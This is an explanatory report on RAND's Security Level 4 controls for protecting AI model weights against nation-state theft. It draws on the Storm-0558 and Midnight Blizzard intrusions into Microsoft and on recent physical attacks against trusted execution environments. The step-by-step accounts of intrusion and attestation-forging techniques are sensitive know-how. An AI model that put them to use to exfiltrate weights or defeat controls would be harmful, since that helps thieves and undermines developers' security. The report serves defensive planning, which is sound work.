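# Controls That Protect AI Model Weights Against Standard Nation-State Cyber Operations

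## What the level is meant to stop and what it adds

Model weights are the numbers that a neural network learns during training. Anyone who has the weights and the architecture, the plan of how the network's parts connect, can run the model on suitable chips. Security Level 4 (SL4) is meant to stop most of the routine operations that the world's most capable states would use to steal the weights through spying or hacking. It is the fourth of five levels that Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) defined in *Securing AI Model Weights* for RAND, an American nonprofit research organization. The levels run from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which might plausibly stop the few operations that the strongest states care about most.

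### Why thieves want the weights, and why size helps the defender

Producing weights takes data, research and an enormous amount of computing. RAND (2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running the finished model is cheap by comparison, at an estimated less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A thief who has the weights also needs chips and the model's architecture, which it may be possible to infer from the structure of the weights.

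Nobody can undo the theft of model weights. A developer that serves its model over the internet can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but it cannot do any of this with a copy on someone else's machines. The thief can also duplicate the copy, sell it or post it online, so even finding the stolen file would achieve little.

Model weights are practical to protect because they are large. The weights of leading models take up terabytes, and moving that much data out of a building or across a network takes time and leaves traces. Ideas and code lack this protection. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study of how to protect research know-how, points out that some of the most important ideas in the field are small enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Engineers also need to know the architecture to improve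 it, whereas hardly anyone needs to read the full weights. Most staff only need to send the model an input and get an output back.

The size of a model's weights protects them less than the full file size suggests, because a thief may settle for a compressed version or part of the model. The effective weight size is the least data a thief would need to take to get a useful model. The levels cover only theft, copying and imitation of the weights. They don't cover customers misusing a model through its public interface, so a developer could reach SL4 without having solved that problem.

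### The attacker

RAND sorts attackers into five categories of "operational capacity" (OC), based on the resources available to a single operation, and matches each security level (SL) to one category, with SL4 matched to OC4. An OC4 operation is roughly comparable to 100 people working for a year with a budget of up to $10 million. Besides hackers, the team includes people experienced in recruiting human sources and in physical operations. It is backed by a state that can provide legal cover and intercept communications, and it has a large stock of tools and access from earlier work. The top cyber-capable countries can each run more than 100 such operations a year.

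OC3, the category below, covers about ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to $1 million, or a disgruntled employee with far fewer resources but real access. OC5, the category above, covers about 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion and skills years ahead of the public state of the art.

The step from OC3 to OC4 is more than a tenfold budget. RAND asked experts to score 38 methods of attack from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high) for each category, and Nevo and colleagues print the results. Some methods barely change. Tricking staff into giving up access scores 5 for criminals and for states alike, and bribery and extortion score 4 for both. The gap opens elsewhere:

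- A ready supply of zero-days (software flaws that the vendor does not yet know about or has not yet mitigated) goes from 2 to 4.
- Wiretaps and eavesdropping go from 2 to 4.
- Getting past physical access controls goes from 1 to 3, as does placing an agent among the company's job candidates.
- Finding an extra, less protected copy of the data goes from 3 to 5.

RAND counts eight attack methods that are probably out of reach for OC3 and below but feasible for states, though the report's summary puts the number at about a dozen. The feasibility scores assume a victim with only SL1 protection, so a defender can use them to decide which attacks to plan for, but not to estimate how an SL4 system would fare.

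An SL4 system "can likely thwart most standard operations". This definition is hedged by both "likely" and "most", and it concerns operations one at a time. If a system stopped 95 percent of OC4 operations, to take an illustrative figure, and faced ten independent ones, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. A developer that several states target year after year therefore needs to stop far more than "most" operations, or to detect and interrupt those that get past the first defenses.

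### What SL3 already requires

The levels are cumulative, so an SL4 system contains everything in SL1 to SL3. Limits on the number of copies, the people with access and the ways to reach the weights are among the best-known controls, but they all start at SL3, so having them does not by itself show that a system meets SL4. The table condenses RAND's lists. Its first column combines SL1 and SL2, which RAND describes as fundamentals and current industry best practice.

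| | Ordinary commercial practice | What SL3 already requires | What SL4 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Storage** | Encrypted weights on servers, never on laptops; staff may make copies inside the network if the copies follow the rules | A few centrally managed locations, on machines kept apart from less secure uses; no extra copies by individual staff | Physically separate enclaves (a device, a room or a data center) with few, defined connections; encryption during use where the chips support it |
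| **Output limits** | None | A cap where users run their own code on a connected machine; a limit on queries per login | A hardware cap on all connections out of the enclave, added together |
| **Interfaces** | Direct access for the development team, after login with a hardware key | Access only through reviewed software, an output-capped environment or an isolated network | Special-purpose hardware that cannot run arbitrary code and accepts only simple requests |
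| **People** | The whole relevant development team | At most 100 people with output-capped access, 50 with access on an isolated network and 20 able to make copies; background checks | No lower numbers, but stricter vetting and monitoring; occasional integrity tests |
| **Approval** | A record of each access, with no second person | Two people for changes to sensitive code; several, including a key executive, for a full copy of the weights | A wait of, for example, 24 hours before a change to the interface code takes effect; no one or two people can enter the enclave without further approval |
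| **Devices** | Managed laptops with encrypted disks; security updates within 7 days | Critical updates within two days; network access only for devices that comply with policy | Stripped-down operating systems; automatic verification before network access; no phones or laptops near the enclave |
| **Suppliers** | A security review of each new vendor | Security equal to the developer's own for any supplier that could reach sensitive material; an inventory of all software | Only pre-approved applications; build records that show where software came from; source-code audits of hardware |
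| **Monitoring** | A log of sensitive actions that staff cannot edit | Automated detection of unusual behavior, plus human spot checks | Hardware protection for the logs; an alert for any communication outside known uses |
| **Security staff** | A qualified team on call day and night | Two dozen people or 5 percent of headcount, whichever is larger; at least one with hands-on experience of state-level intrusions | About 100 people or more; at least ten with that experience; some able to find new zero-days |
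| **Independent layers** | None | Two | Four |

An independent layer is a defense that the security team believes would hold even if an attacker had defeated all the others.

The "People" row has the same numbers for SL4 as for SL3. Rather than reduce how many people have access, SL4 focuses on limiting what they can physically do with it. Some of the experts RAND interviewed insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

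### Hardware in place of trust

The separate rows reflect one change in principle. At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software assurances or general-purpose hardware at the points where a failure would expose the weights. It requires whatever the defense depends on at those points to be built into hardware.

At SL3, the output cap may be a program on the server that counts outgoing data and stops it at a limit. An attacker with a zero-day in the operating system can take over the server and turn the program off, and the OC4 scores suggest that a state will often have such a zero-day. If the limit instead comes from a cable that can carry only so much data per second, the attacker cannot change it remotely. The same reasoning applies to the special-purpose interface chips, because a device that cannot run new code gives an intruder much less to exploit.

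RAND does not apply the principle everywhere. It labels the waiting period for code changes a software limitation, meaning that someone who controls the code-review system might get around it. It asks that weights be encrypted during use, but only "when available", because in mid-2024 the AI-chip versions of this technology were not ready for production and did not protect against physical attack.

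The other change is organizational. SL4 requires a company to put leak prevention above other goals and to give its security team a veto, in practice as well as on paper, over network, product and workplace decisions, even commercially important ones. SL4 will also limit the tools a company can use. RAND suspects that standard cloud services cannot provide the isolation SL4 demands, and thinks that popular machine-learning platforms would fail SL4's software review because they depend on so much outside code. Many common tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings already break SL3's rules because they need full access to the weights.

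### How much authority the list has

RAND built the levels from written sources and interviews with 32 experts (the report's conclusion says 31). Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, including eight in security, and six were government national security personnel. The experts scored the attacks, raised objections to draft scores and met in workshops. RAND then placed each countermeasure in the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 on the matching attack, and adjusted the result in further rounds of consultation. The process did not include building a system to the SL4 list and trying to break into it.

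The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3, but they disagreed about the basics of SL4 and SL5, which matter more here. At the extremes, some thought the SL3 list would be enough against every attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also argued heatedly over output caps, which some called incredibly useful and others called both ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. They overwhelmingly supported sound basic security infrastructure and encryption of weights during use.

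RAND calls the lists benchmarks, "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and expects to correct them. SL4 is defined by an outcome, that most OC4 operations fail, and the list is an estimate of the minimum needed to achieve it. A company could therefore implement every item badly and miss the level, or reach it with different measures. A separate RAND study of how the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors enforce security rules identifies four elements that a compliance regime needs: leadership and institutional capacity, security requirements, verification, and enforcement. The SL4 list is at most a draft of the security requirements, with no inspector or pass mark.

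### Why the level matters now

Companies have begun to cite SL4 anyway. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a Responsible Scaling Policy that ties safeguards to what its models can do. Version 3.4, of July 2026, recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" across the industry for two capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability at which a model could do serious harm. Anthropic does not commit to reaching SL4 unilaterally. Because no standard defines SL4, each company also judges for itself whether its security is "roughly in line", so it is more useful to ask a developer which controls it has built and how they would fail.

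In 2024, Nevo and colleagues suggested that the measures needed against the most capable attackers, including physical bandwidth limits and isolated networks, might take around five years to develop and install. If so, a developer that starts this work only once it has a dangerous model would hold that model for years without these protections.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review backed by many governments, reports no known, publicly confirmed case of weight theft as of December 2025. However, RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press coverage of Meta's language model in 2023 and of a model from the French company Mistral in 2024.

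The lack of public reports is weak evidence of safety. Most advanced intruders remain undiscovered for years, according to earlier research that RAND cites, and many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A victim may not notice that someone has copied a file, because the original stays in place. Evidence of how skilled intruders get in therefore has to come from organizations that hold other secrets. RAND lists several U.S. intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft among those that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches.

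## Two state intrusions into Microsoft and what the review board found

The public record of two Microsoft breaches is detailed enough to follow each one step by step. In 2023, a Chinese group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used forged logins to read the email of senior U.S. officials. Beginning in November 2023, a Russian group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard read the email of Microsoft's own executives after guessing the password of an old test account. Neither group is known to have sought model weights, and email is far smaller than a model. The cases are therefore better evidence of how a capable state gets past the logins of a company with a large security budget, and how long it can go unnoticed, than of how it could move terabytes out of a building.

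The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of U.S. officials and private-sector experts attached to the Department of Homeland Security, investigated the Storm-0558 intrusion. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) draws on evidence from 20 organizations, including Microsoft, two victim departments, intelligence agencies and rival cloud companies. The board did not investigate Midnight Blizzard, and most public information about that intrusion comes from Microsoft itself.

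### Storm-0558: how an old consumer key opened government mail

When someone logs in, an identity provider (the service that checks who users are) issues a token, which is signed data that other services accept as proof of the login. The provider signs tokens with a secret key, and anyone who holds that key can create a valid token for any user it covers, without a password or a second check. Storm-0558 had one of these keys, which Microsoft had created in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts.

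The key should no longer have worked in 2023. The board found that Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021 but delayed because of trouble hardening the consumer identity system. Microsoft's identity system for businesses replaced its signing keys automatically. In the consumer system, which was more than 20 years old, staff replaced keys by hand, and infrequently. They stopped replacing them altogether in 2021, after a major cloud outage linked to this manual process. Nothing alerted the responsible teams when a key was old.

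The consumer key should not have opened business mail either. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) traces this flaw to September 2018, when the company began publishing the valid keys for its consumer and business systems in one place so that a single application could serve both kinds of customer. Services then had to check both that a token's signature was genuine and that the key had authority over the account. Microsoft's code library checked only the signature, but the mail system's developers assumed it checked both when they switched to the shared list in 2022. As a result, Exchange Online, Microsoft's mail service for organizations, accepted tokens for business accounts that were signed with a consumer key.

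Together, the key and the flaw let Storm-0558 read essentially any Exchange Online mailbox. Microsoft dates the first access to May 15, 2023, but the board heard that it may have been earlier, since the standard logs went back only 30 days. The group got into the email of 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. Its targets included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the U.S. ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. It took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

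Those numbers reflect the group's choices more than any barrier it faced. Microsoft believes Storm-0558 limited itself to reduce the risk of discovery. The group could also have used the key to sign tokens for other Microsoft services and for outside applications that relied on Microsoft logins. However, Microsoft is confident that only Exchange Online was affected, based on its logs and its tracking of the group.

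### How the State Department noticed

A Microsoft customer, the State Department, found the intrusion. On June 15, 2023, its security staff saw irregularities in access to its mail, and the next day a rule they had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", raised several alerts. The department's rules compared applications' current activity in its mailboxes with their normal activity. The data came from a log called MailItemsAccessed, which Microsoft supplied only with a premium license.

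The board points out that paying for the log was not enough. Few organizations analyzed it in detail, and State could draw on three years of experience with unusual mailbox access. The alerts could have been harmless, and the same rule had given false alarms before, but the staff investigated and called Microsoft that day, a Friday.

Microsoft at first assumed that the group had stolen devices or passwords in the usual way. It did not realize until June 26 that its own identity system had never issued the tokens. In the meantime, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent the first two days of its investigation collecting victims' devices, because Microsoft's initial advice suggested that someone was stealing tokens from phones.

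The Commerce Department had not bought the premium license, so it could not examine the intrusion into its own mail. Microsoft turned on the better logging after the intrusion but could not supply records it had not collected. Microsoft first told Commerce that the group had taken data on June 21, but logs later showed that the first access was on June 6.

Once Microsoft had revoked the key, no legitimate system used it, so investigators could trace every signature made with it to Storm-0558 and work out which accounts the group had accessed. The group almost immediately started phishing (sending deceptive messages to obtain logins) to get back into the same mailboxes.

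An AI developer could not count on a customer to detect the theft of its weights. The State Department noticed the intrusion because the stolen material was its own mail and it kept a record of who read it. Customers have no logs that would show someone copying a developer's weights.

### What Microsoft could not explain

Microsoft does not know how or when Storm-0558 got the key. It drew up 46 hypotheses, including that an insider stole the key as it was being made and that the attackers had a quantum computer able to break the encryption. Nine months after the intrusion was discovered, Microsoft was still investigating them.

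In September 2023, Microsoft published a detailed explanation of the theft. The system that signs tokens sat in an isolated production network. To work there, staff needed background checks, dedicated accounts, secure workstations and hardware login devices, and they could not use email or browse the web. According to this account, a signing system crashed in April 2021 and saved a snapshot of its memory (a crash dump). A software error left the signing key in the snapshot, and staff, unaware of this, moved the file to a debugging environment on the ordinary corporate network. Storm-0558 later took over an engineer's account with access to that environment. Microsoft had no logs showing the theft because it had not kept them long enough, but it called this the most probable route.

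Microsoft had not found any crash dump containing the key. It told the board in November 2023 that it had realized this soon after publishing the post, but it did not correct the post until March 12, 2024, after repeated questions. Microsoft had also told the board that the errors were "not material". The board disagreed, because customers who believed that the company had found and fixed the flaw could not judge their own risk.

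After the correction, Microsoft's leading hypothesis is still that operational errors let the key out of the signing environment and that the group reached it through a compromised engineer's account. According to the board, however, Microsoft no longer considered the crash dump more probable than other explanations.

Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks, a maker of 5G technology, in April 2020. It believes that Storm-0558 had already compromised an Affirmed engineer's device. After Microsoft gave the engineer corporate credentials and the device joined the corporate network, the group captured a login token and reused it. Storm-0558 stayed in the network from April to August 2021 and looked for documents about how Microsoft managed identities and its cloud. Microsoft has no direct evidence connecting this intrusion to the stolen key, but it suspects a connection because it knows of no other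 Storm-0558 intrusion into its network.

If the key was stolen in 2021, it became more powerful afterward, because the mail system did not accept consumer keys for business accounts until its 2022 update. The debugging theory is unproven, but anyone who isolates model weights has to plan for the risk it describes. Engineers need to move diagnostic files out of isolated systems, and a snapshot of a machine's memory may contain whatever data the machine was processing.

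### Midnight Blizzard: from a test account to the executives' mail

The U.S. and British governments identify Midnight Blizzard as Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. Microsoft (2024) reports that in late November 2023 the group got into an old account by password spraying, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts. This did not require an unknown software flaw. The account was in a test tenant, a separate area of Microsoft's cloud that staff had set up for trials and that served no customers.

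The account had no second login factor, so the password was enough. Microsoft says that to avoid detection, the group targeted a small number of accounts, made few password guesses on each, and sent its traffic through residential proxies, which are ordinary home internet connections that also carry legitimate users' traffic. The addresses changed so often that searching for known malicious ones was useless.

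A test account should have been a poor prize. However, the group found an old test application that had elevated rights in Microsoft's corporate environment. The application used OAuth, a standard that lets one program act on data in another without a user logging in each time. From there the group took four steps:

1. It created more OAuth applications of its own.
2. It created a new user account in the corporate environment and used it to consent to those applications.
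3. It used the old test application to give them a role called "full_access_as_app", which allows access to mailboxes in Exchange Online.
4. It logged in as the applications and collected mail.

This intrusion was harder to remove than one that relied on a stolen password, because applications can keep working after the owner of the first account locks the intruder out. The mailboxes belonged to senior leaders and to employees in cybersecurity, legal and other functions. Midnight Blizzard was at first looking for what Microsoft knew about the group.

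Microsoft's security team detected the attack on January 12, 2024, six or seven weeks after it began, by using its knowledge of the group's habits to review mail activity in its logs. A week later, the company announced that it had no evidence that the group had accessed source code, production systems or AI systems.

That statement did not hold for source code. In a March update, Microsoft (2024) reported that in recent weeks, after the intrusion had been discovered, the group had used information from the stolen mail to gain, or try to gain, further access, including to some source code repositories and internal systems. Microsoft also mentioned "secrets of different types", which here means things like passwords and access keys that people had put in messages.

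The group also took messages between U.S. federal agencies and Microsoft. In response, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal networks, issued an emergency directive, *ED 24-02*, in April 2024.

For a company that guards model weights, the intruders' path is more worrying than the stolen mail. They entered through a system that nobody considered sensitive, found a forgotten connection to a sensitive one, and read mail until they learned how to get further in. Microsoft has published no evidence that the group reached any model, but source code repositories are the kind of place where a company would keep a model's architecture and training code.

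### The board's findings

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the Storm-0558 intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It blamed avoidable errors: the halt to key replacement, the missing alerts, the faulty token check, the acquired company's compromised laptop, and the failure to notice the loss of the key. It also criticized Microsoft for being slow to correct its public explanation. Although Midnight Blizzard was outside its review, the board cited that intrusion as a further sign that Microsoft had not yet put security first.

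There is good evidence for calling the reading of government mail "preventable," because either replacing the key on schedule or properly checking its authority would have protected the 22 organizations. It is harder to justify calling the theft of the key preventable, because nobody knows how it happened.

The board also relied on a comparison with Microsoft's rivals. Operation Aurora, a Chinese campaign against Google and more than two dozen other companies in 2009, had shown that states would attack login systems, and the board found that these rivals had redesigned theirs in response. Google records tokens in a database where it can when it issues them, so a forged token has no matching entry. Amazon's cloud signs each request so that the signature authorizes only that action. Oracle gives each customer a separate pair of keys. The board learned of these practices from the companies,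 so the comparison is weaker than an inspection would have been. It recommended that CISA check such practices every year and publish what it finds.

The board made 25 recommendations, some for Microsoft alone and others for all cloud providers or the government. The main ones that bear on protecting a valuable secret are these:

- Microsoft's chief executive and directors should publish a plan for security reform with dates, hold leaders to it, and consider putting new features behind security work.
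- Providers should replace signing keys automatically and often, for example monthly, keep them in isolated systems, and limit how many customers one key can cover.
- They should log every access to signing keys and keep the logs for as long as the key is in use and at least two years after it expires.
- Large companies should check the businesses they acquire for intruders.
- Customers should get security logs at no extra charge, with at least six months of history.

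The rule on keeping logs addresses Microsoft's biggest difficulty. Microsoft assigned teams to every hypothesis but could not reconstruct the theft because it lacked old records.

### What Microsoft accepted and what it says it has fixed

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a U.S. House committee in June 2024 that the company accepted responsibility for every issue the board had raised. In January 2025, before the board could follow up, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board. The board had by then begun to review Chinese intrusions into American telecommunications companies.

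The public record of repairs therefore comes largely from Microsoft. The company launched its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, before the board reported, and Computer Weekly's *Microsoft shares progress on Secure Future Initiative* describes how the board's criticism led it to expand the program. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) puts the effort at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months.

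Microsoft dealt with the signing keys early. By September 2024 it was generating, storing and automatically replacing them in hardware security modules, devices built to hold keys, for its consumer and business systems, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report*. By April 2025 it had moved the consumer signing service to machines that keep data encrypted in memory. By then, a hardened library was checking 90 percent of business-system tokens for Microsoft's own applications, up from 73 percent, according to Petri's *Microsoft Reinforces Cybersecurity Commitment in Latest Secure Future Initiative Report*. These measures address the old key and the missing check.

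The latest figures, in Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026), are more relevant to the Midnight Blizzard intrusion. Phishing-resistant login methods now cover 99.97 percent of user and device pairs, and the company has removed 1.4 million unused applications. Microsoft also reports 98.7 percent for "cross-boundary credential isolation", which roughly means that a login for one environment should not work in another. Its *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) gives a more cautious assessment of the whole program, with three objectives at their target, three nearly complete, and twelve having made significant progress.

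High percentages are less reassuring than they look because Midnight Blizzard needed only one account and one application, and an intruder will search for whatever remains unprotected. It also matters whether the count includes neglected test tenants, since the unprotected account was in one. Microsoft's own testers still find the underlying problem. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Digital Defense Report of October 2026 names "too much standing access, too loosely enforced" as the core failure they exploit.

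### Which control would have broken each step

The table's entries are judgments based on the published facts, assuming that each control works as intended. Three steps have no clear answer, because nobody knows how the key left the signing environment, Microsoft has not explained which secrets gave access to which repositories, and blocking IP addresses does not work against an intruder who routes traffic through home internet connections.

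| Step | Control that would have broken it | How clearly |
|---|---|---|
| **Storm-0558:** a compromised device from an acquired company joins the network (2021) | A search for intruders before the device gets access | Clearly, if the search finds them; the link to the key theft is unproven |
| The group reuses an engineer's login token (2021) | Tokens that work only on one device or in one session | Clearly if the group uses another machine; less so if it works from the engineer's own |
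| The signing key leaves its isolated environment (date unknown) | Perhaps hardware that never releases the key | **No clear answer**, because the route is unknown |
| The 2016 key still works in 2023 | Automatic replacement of keys, with alerts for old ones | Clearly for this key; a newly stolen one would work until the next replacement |
| A consumer key opens business mail | One shared library that checks each key's authority | Clearly for the 22 organizations, but consumer accounts would stay exposed |
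| Microsoft's services accept forged tokens | A database of every token issued | Clearly for Microsoft's own services, but not for outside services that rely on its logins |
| The group has access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks | Detailed logs and alerts for unusual access | Partly: they shorten the theft but do not prevent it |
| **Midnight Blizzard:** the group guesses a test account's password | A second login factor, preferably a hardware key | Clearly |
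| The group hides behind home internet connections | Alerts based on behavior rather than addresses | **No clear answer**: alerts may expose the group, but they do not stop the traffic |
| An old test application gives access to corporate systems | Removal of unused applications; no rights that cross from test to corporate systems | Clearly |
| The group gives its own applications access to mailboxes | A second person's approval for such rights | Probably, unless the group can also change the approval rule |
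| The applications collect executives' mail | Limits on which mailboxes an application can read | Partly: limits reduce the loss |
| Information in the mail leads to source code | No secrets in mail; quick replacement of exposed ones; logins tied to hardware | **No clear answer**, because Microsoft has not published which secrets worked where |

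## Keeping few copies of the weights, in isolated enclaves

Midnight Blizzard got into Microsoft through an old test account. A developer can similarly lose track of copies of its model weights, because training runs, research projects and backups all leave them behind. Before it builds stronger defenses, the developer has to find those copies, delete most of them, and move the rest to isolated enclaves with few ways for data to leave.

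RAND describes the result rather than the route to it, but its requirements suggest an order of work:

1. List every copy: training checkpoints, research and production copies, backups, and anything that a partner cloud holds.
2. Delete the copies that nobody needs and merge those that serve the same purpose.
3. Assign each remaining copy to an enclave.
4. Write down every connection the enclave needs, what it may carry and in which direction, and remove all others.

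Listing the copies is probably the hardest part. Engineers save checkpoints during training so that they can resume after a crash, and each checkpoint is also "a portable copy of the model" (Foundation for American Innovation, *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, 2026). The same study found that widely used security standards do not adequately cover access to checkpoints, so a certificate under one of them is little evidence that a developer controls its copies.

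The list of copies has to include compressed versions and large fragments. RAND advises developers to assume that a version with 4 bits per weight still works well, and that a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities for some models. Copies can also sit in memory snapshots or on failed drives awaiting disposal. Staff may have forgotten some copies, so it makes sense to search storage for very large files and check the records of past training jobs.

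One forgotten copy removes most of the protection that enclaves provide, because a thief needs only one copy. Suppose a developer has four copies in enclaves, each with a 1 percent chance of theft in a year, and a forgotten fifth with a 30 percent chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing at least one copy is 1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.7, or about 33 percent. Even if theft from the four enclaves were impossible, the chance would still be 30 percent. These figures are illustrative, but RAND's experts rated finding such a copy as highly feasible for a state.

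RAND allows separate copies of the weights for training, research and production, and sets no maximum number. However, a long training run keeps producing checkpoints, so the list of copies will soon be out of date unless the training system can write checkpoints only to approved storage. Several people must also approve any new full copy.

Developers are most likely to overlook the connections used for maintenance. Servers contain small controllers that let staff restart and repair them remotely, usually over a separate management network. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that an intruder who takes over this network could spread through a whole cluster. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, includes management networks among the routes for stealing weights.

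To check that the list of connections is complete, RAND recommends software that runs inside the enclave and keeps trying to copy itself and contact the internet. A human team should also start from a server that holds the weights and look for a way to get data out.

### What the enclave looks like

An enclave can be anything from a single device to a data center, and its size determines which connections are restricted. If the enclave is a server, the restrictions apply to every connection that server has. If it is a data center, they apply to traffic between the building and everything outside it, including the developer's own offices.

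A smaller enclave gives an intruder less to exploit, but large models run on many chips at once. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, training also moves so much data between machines that dividing up the network and inspecting the traffic become less useful. An enclave covering a whole data center is therefore more practical for training, although the developer then has to trust far more machines and people inside it. A data center that serves customers may also hold the weights in the memory of many servers, so in practice, keeping few copies means keeping the weights in few enclaves.

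To limit eavesdropping, RAND requires at SL4 that machines that store or use the weights not share a room with untrusted devices, be visible through a window, or stand near a thin wall with an untrusted space behind it. These measures protect against only the simplest TEMPEST attacks, which reconstruct data from the signals that electronic equipment gives off.

The developer also removes any means of communication that the machines do not need. Staff take out cameras, speakers, audio boards, Wi-Fi modules and antennas, and they remove the USB ports or fill them with epoxy. RAND recommends this even if the room contains no other devices, because it gives an intruder less to connect to.

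SL3 already requires two locked doors or staffed checkpoints between public areas and the machines, along with frequent sweeps for intruders and hidden devices. At SL4, guards and electronic systems on every route to the enclave enforce the rule that one or two people may not enter without further approval. The developer records each entry in a visitor book and electronically. The ban on phones and laptops also covers USB sticks.

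These rules are hardest to keep during repairs, because replacing a broken part brings a technician and hardware close to the weights. RAND acknowledges that it may become harder to make sure people carry no digital devices. It asks for a test team to attack the building as well as the network, which is a better check than reading the visitor log.

### Why standard cloud service falls short

Cloud providers keep costs down by sharing buildings, machines and staff among customers. SL3 already rules out sharing the machines that hold weights with other organizations. At SL4, the developer's hardware needs at least its own room, and a hardware-enforced cap must cover all data leaving it. RAND therefore doubts that standard cloud services can meet these conditions, though it thinks a custom arrangement might.

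Even an enclave in a separate room needs limits on who can enter. SL4 bars third parties from the weights and the enclave, but a cloud provider's technicians normally maintain its machines. The developer would need a custom contract specifying who does repairs and who controls the guards. A developer that cannot get those terms may hope to let the provider run the machines and use encryption to keep it from reading the weights.

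### Encrypting the weights during use

Ordinary encryption protects weights on a drive or a network, but a chip has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing aims to protect them while the model runs by using a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that isolates code and data from the machine's operating system and operator. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of what software it has loaded, which lets a remote party check the machine before trusting it.

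RAND sets three conditions for confidential computing at SL4:

- The TEE protects against physical attacks.
- The key that encrypts the weights is created inside the TEE and never leaves it.
- The TEE runs only audited, signed code that can output the model's response but not the weights or the key.

RAND judged confidential computing on AI chips unready in 2024, but Nvidia's Blackwell graphics processors (GPUs) now protect much of the path that weights take. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Blackwell's confidential mode encrypts the links between the main processor (CPU) and the GPU, and between GPUs. A remote checker verifies the CPU and GPU, and the GPU releases the session keys only after that check succeeds.

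The GPU's protection still depends on a TEE in the CPU, and vendors' security guarantees exclude physical attacks (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*). TEEs are also difficult to operate day to day. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes a substantial gap between demonstrations and production systems. Developers have to manage keys for large numbers of machines, and it is unclear how their staff should investigate an incident when they cannot look inside the TEE.

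### Attacks that cost less than a laptop

Researchers published several physical attacks on CPU TEEs in 2025 and 2026. Three use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. The table compares these with Fabricked, which needs no extra hardware. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | How it works | Cost of the hardware | Vendors' response |
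|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Battering RAM** (2025) | Physical access to a server with DDR4 | Redirects protected memory addresses to places the attacker controls | About $50 | Intel and AMD call it out of scope |
| **TEE.fail** (2025) | Physical access to a server with DDR5 | Watches encrypted memory traffic and works out secret keys | Under $1,000 | Intel and AMD call it out of scope; AMD plans no fix |
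| **DDRop** (2026) | Brief physical access to a server with DDR5, plus control of its software | Discards new data so that the processor reads old data | $159 | Intel and AMD call it out of scope |
| **Fabricked** (2026) | Control of an AMD server's startup software | Leaves memory routing open to changes that should be locked | None | AMD issued firmware updates |

Battering RAM and TEE.fail exploit the same weakness. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on limiting such attacks, explains that the processor encrypts the same data at the same memory address to the same result every time until the key changes. An attacker can therefore recognize repeated values or replay old ones without knowing the key. Fixing this requires changing the encryption circuits inside the processor.

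The Hacker News (2025) reported that Battering RAM's interposer behaves normally at first and turns malicious when the attacker flips a switch. TEE.fail only eavesdrops, but its results are worse for AI developers. The Hacker News also reported that TEE.fail extracted keys that sign attestations, in some cases from fully updated machines. With those keys, an attacker can make an AI job appear to run under Nvidia's GPU protection when it is unprotected.

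*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) exploits a different omission. The processor can confirm that data in memory is encrypted, but not that it is the latest version. The attack uses a purpose-built board that causes an error in a write command and then blocks the error signal, so the memory module discards the command without the processor detecting it.

On Intel's TDX, a TEE for whole virtual machines, the researchers used this to keep the firmware from clearing a table that controls access to memory. The table kept entries that they had planted, which let them reach any address. They then did two things:

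- They switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, copied its memory unencrypted, and restored the original settings. Each attempt had a 50 percent chance of working.
- They gave a virtual machine of their own the attestation of a trusted one.

A stronger TDX setting stops the attack on other people's virtual machines, but not the false attestation. The attack has a more limited effect on AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. For model weights, false attestation may be the greater danger, because a developer's systems could send the decryption key to a machine the thief controls.

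The vendors' replies are consistent with what they promised. AMD, in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), said it does not plan to fix TEE.fail because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks, and Intel (2025) still treats such attacks as out of scope. SecurityWeek reported that both companies responded the same way to Battering RAM. But RAND's first condition requires protection against physical attacks, so a developer cannot meet it by turning on the confidential mode of current chips.

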